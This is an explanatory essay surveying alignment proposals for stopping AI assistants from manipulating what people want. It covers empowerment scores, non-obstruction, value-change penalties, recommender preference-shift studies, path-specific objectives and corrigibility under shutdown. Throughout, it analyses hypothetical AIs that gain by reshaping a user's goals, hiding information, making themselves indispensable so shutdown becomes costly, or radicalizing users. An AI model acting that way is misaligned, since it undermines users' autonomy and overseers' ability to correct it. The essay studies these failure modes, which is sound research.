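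An empty tray, for instance, counts as a goal like any other. The diner's best way to get one is to order cake, which fails 70% of the time. If the kitchen raised the cake's success rate from 30% to 50%, her power would fall slightly, from 1.56 to 1.52 bits, because she could get an empty tray less reliably.

The appendix version also favors the useless switches again. With almost no discount for delay, the board of seven switches scores about 9.2 bits, because every sequence of switch positions now counts as a goal. The interface that lets the person achieve any of her four real goals scores about 4. The score also still depends on how finely the world model divides up the world, since there are more goals to count if the model distinguishes tomato soup from pea soup.

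Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for faults in the whole approach, but no detailed outside critique seems to have appeared. The closest is work by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig. They don't claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself, and they have announced a second manuscript on how an objective of this kind "can game the choice of its own goal family".

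### Weighting goals by what the person seems to want

Ignoring people's actual goals has an obvious cost, since the diner's assistant may spend its time improving fish. In their conclusion, Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest a compromise. The assistant would start out ignorant of a person's goals, form beliefs about them from what she does, and replace the plain sum with an average weighted by those beliefs:

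I = log₂ (sum over goals of w × C^ζ)

Here w is the probability the assistant currently assigns to her having a given goal. Designers could choose any point between pure empowerment and ordinary assistance by adjusting how fast the assistant learns and forgets.

This brings back the direct pressure to change what she wants. Suppose she has two possible goals, an easy one with a capability of 0.9 and a hard one with 0.3, and ζ is 2. If the assistant thinks that they are equally likely, her score is

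log₂ (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09) = log₂ 0.45 = −1.15 bits

The score is negative because it is the logarithm of a weighted average of numbers below 1. If the assistant comes to believe that she is 80% likely to want the easy goal, the score rises by about 0.57 bits to log₂ 0.666 = −0.59 bits, although she can't do anything she couldn't do before. With the original plain sum, the score would be −0.15 bits in both cases.

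The table shows how this gain compares with the reward for useful work.

| | Weights 50/50 | Weights 80/20 | All weight on the easy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard goal has a capability of 0.30 | −1.15 | −0.59 | −0.30 |
| Assistant raises it to 0.72 | −0.59 | −0.41 | −0.30 |

With equal weights, the assistant would have to raise her capability for the hard goal from 0.30 to about 0.72 to gain as much as it does from the change in weights. With 80/20 weights, the same improvement is worth only 0.18 bits, and when she is certain to want the easy goal, it is worth nothing. So each shift in weight toward the easy goal gives the assistant less reason to help with the hard one.

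Making her wants more varied does not by itself raise the score, although it does under effective empowerment and Harms's first formula. The sum is an ordinary weighted average, so it is highest when all the weight is on the easiest goal. If her capability were 0.9 for both goals, every set of weights would give the same score.

The preference for reliability makes the pressure stronger. With ζ = 1, moving the weights from 50/50 to 80/20 would add 0.38 bits instead of 0.57. Soft maximization does little to weaken the pressure. With an assistant setting of 5 and the other settings at 1, the assistant is about seven times as likely to choose a plan with a lasting gain of 0.57 bits as one that leaves the score unchanged.

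Better reasoning about evidence would solve only part of the problem. If the assistant tricked her into choosing the easy goal once, a careful reasoner would know why she chose it and wouldn't treat the choice as evidence of what she wants. But if the assistant's campaign really changed her mind, updating toward the easy goal would be correct, and the assistant would get the higher score with accurate beliefs.

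The weighted score can also discourage the assistant from finding out what she wants. Suppose the weights are 50/50 and it could ask her. If she named the easy goal, the score would be −0.30 bits, and if she named the hard one, −3.47. The average is −1.89, which is worse than the −1.15 the assistant gets by not asking. It would therefore ask only if it expected her answer to let it help enough to make up the difference.

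The incentive to change what people want comes from letting the weights on their goals change. In the supplement to the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham gave goals different weights according to how specific they were, in an example about dividing resources between two people. Those weights were fixed, so changing what someone wanted couldn't have affected them. Designers could also have the assistant judge each plan using today's weights, even for events years away. That would have the same advantage and drawback as scoring an assistant by the preferences a person started with.

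Another option is to give the assistant no credit for increasing people's power. An appendix to the 2026 version describes using the measure as a constraint. The assistant helps its principal in the ordinary way but may not take actions that would reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. In a 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Heitzig favours a similar design, in which hard-coded software rules out actions with more than a small risk of reducing aggregate power, then ranks the rest by other standards, such as predicted helpfulness and honesty.

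He is sceptical of simply instructing a language model to empower people. He told a bot running on Claude Opus 4.6 to increase human empowerment but not to maximize it, and the bot still often tells people that it is trying to maximize empowerment.

With this kind of filter, an assistant would rarely gain by changing someone's goals to raise her power score, because any action that passes is good enough. The ranking of permitted actions could still reward changing her goals. If it relies on a model trained to predict human approval, the assistant could choose the permitted action that makes her easiest to please.

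## Attempts to protect a person's values by comparison with a world without the assistant

A filter like Heitzig's stops an assistant from reducing people's power, but the assistant may still gain by making its principal easier to please. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by comparing what happens to the person with a baseline, meaning what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. Designers can then check whether the assistant has changed the person's values or made them harder to act on, without deciding which values are good. However, it is difficult to define what counts as doing nothing.

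### Leaving every goal at least as achievable

In 2020 Alex Turner, whose work on power and attainable utility appeared earlier, proposed a condition called non-obstruction. Designers pick a set of goals that a person might have. An AI is non-obstructive if she would do at least as well with the AI on as with it off, whichever of those goals she had:

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in the set

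V(P, on) is how well goal P is achieved on average if the AI is on and the person follows pol(P), Turner's notation for the policy she would follow if P were her goal. If P is painting the walls blue, pol(P) is her plan for getting them painted blue. Because her policy depends on her goal, an AI that never learns the goal can still meet the condition by leaving enough of the outcome up to her.

Turner illustrates this with a small game. Without the AI, a person can choose between doughnuts and dogs. If she turns the AI on, it chooses for her, and it can also choose pancakes. An AI that always chooses pancakes obstructs anyone who would rather have doughnuts or dogs, and one that always chooses dogs obstructs doughnut lovers. Any fixed choice obstructs somebody, whereas an AI that let her choose would obstruct nobody.

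Turner considered an AI manipulative if it reliably steers a person toward a certain kind of action, whatever she prefers. But he suspected that asking directly about unwanted manipulation was the wrong question, and expected a good theory to deal with it indirectly. In his example, he asks an AI to help him buy shoes. If he ends up with blue shoes whatever he originally wanted, the AI has probably manipulated him, and it has also obstructed most of the preferences he might have had. Non-obstruction therefore rules out manipulation that leaves a person worse off by the standard of any goal in the set.

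The condition doesn't rule out changing what a person wants. Suppose a woman wants her town to have a good library, and could get halfway there by herself, for a score of 0.5. The AI gets her to care about golf instead, and what she still does for the library is worth only 0.1. But the AI contributes another 0.6, so the total is 0.7. The condition holds for this goal because 0.7 is more than the 0.5 she could have reached alone. It would have failed only if the AI had contributed less than 0.4.

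Even this much protection depends on how designers model her policy. The figure of 0.1 is based on the assumption that pol(P) describes how someone who starts out wanting a library would react to the AI's persuasion. If pol(P) instead describes someone who keeps campaigning for the library whatever the AI tells her, the model omits the conversion, and the AI could pass without contributing anything.

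Another forum user pointed out that the condition can also stop an AI from giving people useful information. Suppose a person isn't sure which of two goals is really hers, and her default plan serves the second goal well and the first one badly. The AI has found a plan that is 99% as good as her default for the second goal and much better for the first. Telling her about it would leave her slightly worse off on the second goal, so the condition forbids it. An AI that had to satisfy the condition might therefore hide information that could change somebody's mind. Turner and the critic agreed that allowing a small loss, such as 2%, would deal with the likely cases. Turner also said he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want AIs they can correct, not as a rule for choosing an AI's actions.

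Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a formal version of non-obstruction for AIs that people can shut down. It pairs each change in what a person wants with a change in how she behaves. An AI is non-obstructive if, for every pair, she does at least as well with the AI as she would if it shut down. They call a person vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the AI continue would be worse for her. They prove that an AI is non-obstructive, across all changes that leave her vigilant, if and only if it obeys shutdown requests and ensures that she is vigilant.

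The theorem still allows the AI to change her, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge. In their example, an AI cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. If the cure helps her more than the manipulation harms her, a vigilant person would let the AI continue. In the library case, the AI's good works likewise outweigh the conversion.

Carey and Everitt's baseline is shutting the AI down after it has already acted, rather than never having turned it on, as in Turner's. This creates a loophole that Turner's baseline doesn't have, because an AI can pass their test by making itself so indispensable that shutdown would be a disaster. To close the loophole, they also require caution, which means that shutting the AI down must not leave the person below a neutral level of welfare on average.

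### Charging the AI for changing values

Non-obstruction protects how well a person's goals turn out. Harms tried to protect the values themselves. Since his repaired measure of power was indifferent to changes in them, he multiplied the score by a second factor:

score = empowerment × similarity

Harms uses "empowerment" to mean how much the AI raises a person's expected power, compared with the null policy of doing nothing. Similarity compares the values the person is likely to have given what the AI does with those she would be likely to have under the null policy. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Harms suggested exp(−KL) as one way to calculate it, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.

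If the AI causes a shift with a KL divergence of 0.1, similarity falls to exp(−0.1) = 0.905, and the AI loses 9.5% of its score. The AI therefore still gets a higher score by changing the person if the change raises empowerment by more than 10.5%. The table applies this calculation to Queen Alice and a kitchen that serves only pizza and cake.

| Alice's taste under the null policy | Her taste after the AI acts | KL | Share of score lost | Empowerment must grow by a factor of more than |
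|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to love either | 72% likely to love pizza | 0.10 | 9.5% | 1.105 |
| Equally likely to love either | Almost certain to love pizza | 0.69 | 50% | 2 |
| 95% likely to love cake | 95% likely to love pizza | 2.65 | 93% | 14 |

Reversing a settled taste is expensive, but making up an undecided person's mind for her is much cheaper.

The penalty removes a fraction of the score, so the AI will accept a larger change in Alice's values if it gives her more power. Suppose the AI could raise her power by 10 points a dinner by training the careless servants she keeps out of fondness, or by 19 points by making her stop caring about them, so that she replaces them. The second plan scores higher if the change in her values has a KL below ln(19/10), or about 0.64. If changing her values gave her ten times as much power, the AI would accept a KL of up to 2.3, which is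 most of the way to reversing a settled taste.

Harms and his readers found several problems with this factor. It penalizes every change in values that the AI causes, including changes that people would welcome on reflection. Harms gave the example of an AI that changes people's values by talking to them about the history of philosophy. He thought an AI with this penalty might even brainwash someone into unlearning what its earlier help had taught her.

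A commenter added that the factor stops the AI from defending people against other manipulators. Suppose that under the null policy, where the AI does nothing, a propagandist has an 80% chance of converting Alice, and that building a fortress would reduce this to 5%. The KL divergence between her likely values with the fortress and under the null policy is 1.34, so protecting her would reduce the AI's score by 74%, even if she had asked for the fortress. Harms agreed, and thought that in an extreme case the AI might manipulate her on the propagandist's behalf, to bring her values back to what they would have been.

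The baseline can also include manipulation by a replacement AI. If an AI did nothing for years, its owner would probably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have gradually changed her values, the original AI scores higher by making the same changes itself. Turner's off switch has a similar problem, since someone whose AI won't start may start a similar one. When a reader raised this, Turner answered that he meant a reasonable, limited comparison, such as with what people could achieve by themselves in a month.

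### A baseline that lasts one minute

Harms also replied by shortening the period of comparison. He imagined an AI that has a tiny chance of freezing in any given minute and otherwise acts normally. The baseline is then what its principal would value if it froze for only this minute, which is nearly what she values now. This AI could build the fortress, because its score no longer depends on what the propagandist would have achieved over many years. It also has no reason to copy the manipulation of an imaginary successor, since nobody would build a new AI after a one-minute freeze.

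The drawback is that slow changes incur almost no penalty. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change, so an AI that divides a change into many steps incurs a much smaller total penalty. Moving Alice from evenly divided to 72% likely to love pizza in a single step lowers the score by 9.5%. If the AI made the same change in a hundred equal steps, and compared each with freezing for that step alone, each step would lower the score by only about 0.001%.

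An AI that cares only about its principal's present power has less reason to carry out a long campaign to change what the principal wants, and Harms also suggested, for other reasons, giving the present most of the weight. But a short baseline would do little to discourage an AI from gradually changing people as a side effect of its ordinary work, because each day's comparison would start from whatever they valued the day before.

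Harms called his version obviously inadequate and regarded the distinction between good and bad changes of values as a loose end. He had hoped that a corrigible AI wouldn't need an account of human values in advance. This proposal still doesn't require one, but he admitted that the AI would have to develop at least a rough understanding of human values to know how to leave them alone.

### Asking what an uninfluenced user would have enjoyed

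The baseline is more concrete for recommender systems, where designers can ask what a user would have come to like if the system had shown her something else. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that learn to shift users' preferences toward whatever is easiest to satisfy. It proposes comparing these shifts with "safe shifts", which designers trust not to be especially harmful.

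They used two kinds of safe shift. In the first, a user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, her preferences develop as they would if she saw randomly chosen content. The researchers would have liked to know how her preferences would develop if she could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect data on people in that position.

For each item the user picks, the penalized system gets a score that adds three measures with equal weight: how much she enjoys the item now, how much she would have enjoyed it with her original preferences, and how much she would have enjoyed it after random recommendations. Carroll's later comparison of eight scoring rules included each of these measures as a separate rule.

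Adding the scores from the three standards protects Bob, whom an assistant could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Once he has changed, showing him a conspiracy theory scores 100 by his current preferences but −100 by each of the other two standards, for a total of −100. Doing nothing scores 10 by all three, for a total of 30. But if the converted Bob loved conspiracy theories enough to give them more than 230, the total would favour converting him over a long enough period. The rule helps Derek, the miserable poet, less, because two of the three standards still favour poetry.

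Carroll and colleagues tested the approach on simulated users, whose preferences drifted toward whatever was convenient given the content they expected to see. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, so a system could increase engagement by moving users toward them. The researchers compared systems that planned ahead with myopic ones, which looked only at the next step. The table shows the average total scores. Rows don't add up exactly to their totals because of rounding.

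| Standard of judgment | Myopic, no penalty | Planning ahead, no penalty | Myopic, penalized | Planning ahead, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the system that planned ahead got the most engagement by moving users' preferences away from where they started and concentrating them in one region. Users enjoyed what they picked, but it would have had no value to them under their original preferences. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to both safe shifts, and engagement fell by 30%.

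The penalized systems were trained to maximize the sum reported in the table, so their high score shows that the training worked, not that users were better off. The random content used as a baseline also shifted the simulated users' preferences, roughly in the opposite direction from the systems that maximized engagement, so a system that matched this baseline would still change what people want.

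A company couldn't read users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from users' choices. The model ranked the systems correctly but overestimated how well the manipulative one did, which planned ahead without a penalty. It estimated that system's sum at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33, and got the sign wrong for the judgment based on random recommendations (2.05 instead of −1.09).

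Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a system that planned ahead would manipulate its users, and they warn that real recommenders may not behave this way. Real people's preferences also change for more complicated reasons than the mix of content they expect. The method must also assume how preferences lead to choices, which is hard to check because nobody can observe preferences.

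### Giving the assistant no credit for the change

Another approach removes the reward for changing people instead of adding a penalty. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate interference can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method rewards an AI for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part.

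The AI scores an action by simulating what would happen if it took that action but the delicate part developed as it would have after some default action. In the first kitchen example, an assistant might consider disparaging cake until the diner comes to prefer soup. In its simulation, it must assume that she still prefers cake, as she would have if it had said nothing. The campaign therefore leaves her chance of getting her favourite dish at 0.3, so the assistant gains nothing from it, but it still gets full credit for fixing the oven.

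This also removes the indirect pressure. If the assistant has to assume that persuasion won't affect her tastes, it also has to assume that persuasion won't lead her to hire a better fishmonger. Heitzig and Potham's model had a similar effect because it drew the person's future goals at random. A path-specific objective can use a realistic forecast of her tastes, as long as the forecast leaves out the assistant's influence.

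Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make this forecast. The most principled is to simulate what would happen if the AI followed a policy that designers trust. Designers can also use a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or assume that it stays as it is now.

They illustrate the result with an AI whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short path, and the AI can push them into the river. An ordinary AI pushes the person in and takes the short path. An AI with a path-specific objective has to assume that the person stays on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

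The researchers then gave the AI a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it pushed the person into the river by accident, and then it deliberately took the short path. They consider this sensible, since the harm is already done. An assistant would treat tastes the same way. If a careless remark put the diner off cake, the assistant would start from her new taste at the next decision and serve her soup. The objective gives the assistant no reason to change her tastes or to avoid changing them, while Harms's factor would have penalized the remark.

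Indifference is enough only if accidental influence is usually harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested an unstable case, a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific versions slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, so in this simulation it changes their preferences even if it has no incentive to.

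An earlier method moved recommenders to a new group of users at every step so that they couldn't benefit from their own influence. This slowed the drift in users' preferences at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted further in the end.

The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influence from many directions and can think critically. But this stability would fail if the content that interests someone most also radicalized her. A recommender could then radicalize her just by showing her what interests her most. The researchers know of no general way to prove that a system is stable.

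Designers using this method also need to know what the person would have wanted if the AI had taken a different action. Experiments generally can't show this for effects beyond a single step, so designers would have to rely on a simulation of the person and on further assumptions about cause and effect.

Jessica Taylor had already proposed a design of this kind in 2016. Carey and Everitt apply it to shutdown and treat it as a special case of a path-specific objective. The AI plans as if its actions couldn't affect whether people tell it to shut down, but still prepares to obey if they do. It has no reason to talk people out of pressing the shutdown button, but it also has no reason to tell them what they need to know to press it at the right time. This kind of objective removes the reason a helpful teacher needs to affect what people think.

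*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025; ICML 2026) applies a related method to changes in the AI's own goal. It scores each action by how well that action would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any updates. In navigation puzzles and with language models writing code, the resulting systems accepted shutdown and new goals and still performed well. The method protects people's ability to change the AI, but it doesn't address whether the AI changes the people who decide on the updates.

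### A billionaire with only vague ideas about charity

All these baselines assume there is a fact about what a person would have valued without the assistant. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, described a case where that fact would be of little use. An ageing billionaire wants to leave money to his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could influence the will by putting unflattering photos of one grandnephew on top. That would plainly be manipulation, and a representative selection would be better.

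Then the billionaire decides to give his money to a good charity instead. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasize administrative costs, tell moving stories, or steer him toward health, animals or economic development. Each approach fits the billionaire's present values but would lead him to a different charity and leave him with different values, so whatever the valet explains first will influence him.

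Comparing the billionaire with how he would have turned out untaught doesn't help the valet choose. Suppose that if the valet did nothing, the billionaire would be equally likely to settle on any of four standards for judging charities. Under Harms's factor, a valet who firmly convinced him of one standard would lose three-quarters of the score, whichever standard it was and however fair the teaching. But a valet who picked a standard at random and talked him into it would lose nothing, because each standard would still have a 25% chance of being the one he ended up with. The factor measures only changes in these probabilities, so it can't distinguish a billionaire who makes up his own mind from one whose valet chose for him at random.

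A path-specific objective would remove the valet's motive for preferring one standard over another, which would help if the valet owned shares in a charity's supplier, but it still wouldn't determine what the valet should say. Armstrong thought that indifference and similar techniques could at best make an AI's manipulation a random walk rather than a process directed at a goal.

Armstrong also doubted that a list of forbidden methods would solve the problem. An AI can learn not to lie, threaten or abuse people, but that doesn't protect them if it can convince anybody of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation. He concluded that designers have to judge influence by comparing its result with what the person ideally should have come to value. The AI would then need to work out most of human values, and avoiding that work was one of the main attractions of corrigibility.

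Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose version of corrigibility Armstrong was criticizing, replied that people could judge influence by its purpose. If he asked an AI what it was trying to achieve in a conversation and it answered that it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it to stop. If it lied, further questions would probably expose an inconsistency or force it to invent an elaborate set of lies, which would be a much more obvious failure. Another commenter applied this to the billionaire, saying it would be fine for the AI to tell him about administrative costs because he is known to be frugal, but not because such charities are easier for it to evaluate.

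This protection works well against an AI with an ulterior motive, but less well against an honest AI that is mistaken. One critic imagined an AI that sincerely believes a moral conclusion, offers to explain the arguments for and against it, and presents them so clearly that they become very convincing. If the AI's view of moral philosophy is slightly biased, the user could question it at length, get honest answers and still reach the wrong conclusion.

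The critic also asked which version of the user the AI should answer to. If it is the original user, nothing pushes the AI back toward her values once she has become convinced of something else. If it is the current user, the AI can change the values that are supposed to correct it. Christiano chose the current user. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in ways they wanted, and he noted that people also risk moral error when they think alone. He thought changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the past few centuries may have altered people's values without their endorsement more than AI will. This is a good reason not to assume that people's values would be free of influence without the assistant. But the billionaire has little idea how he wants his values to change, so an AI that followed his wishes about those changes would still have to supply most of the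 wishes itself.

### An allowance for influence

If every useful answer changes people somewhat, designers could permit some change. One of Harms's readers suggested that an instruction could be taken to allow an ordinary degree of influence. Someone who says "teach me about philosophy" expects to change her mind about some things. The AI should not go to extremes to avoid this, nor exploit it by carefully choosing how it frames each idea. It would consider different ways of carrying out the instruction, prefer those with a typical effect on her values, and check with her if it seemed likely to influence her much more or less than she wanted.

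This would let the AI teach, which Harms's factor discourages. Harms thought the idea was promising but objected that limiting the amount of influence doesn't control how the AI uses it. For example, a propagandist might give resources to any AI that makes its principal adopt certain values. An AI allowed to change its principal's values a little, to teach her philosophy, could instead use that permission to instill the values the propagandist rewards.

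The objection applies even without a propagandist. Suppose the instruction permits a KL divergence of up to 0.1. In the pizza and cake kitchen, the AI could then move an undecided Alice to 72% in favour of pizza or 72% in favour of cake. If its score is higher when she loves pizza, it will choose pizza every time, and a change within the allowance is no longer penalized. A limit on how much the AI may change her preferences therefore works best alongside an objective that gives it no reason to favour one direction, such as a path-specific objective.

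The reader's preference for typical methods would rule out the deal with the propagandist, since philosophy teachers don't usually make such deals. But this would compare the AI with other teachers rather than with a world in which the AI does nothing. Designers would have to decide whose teaching counts as ordinary, and the billionaire could find respectable advisers to recommend any of the four kinds of charity.
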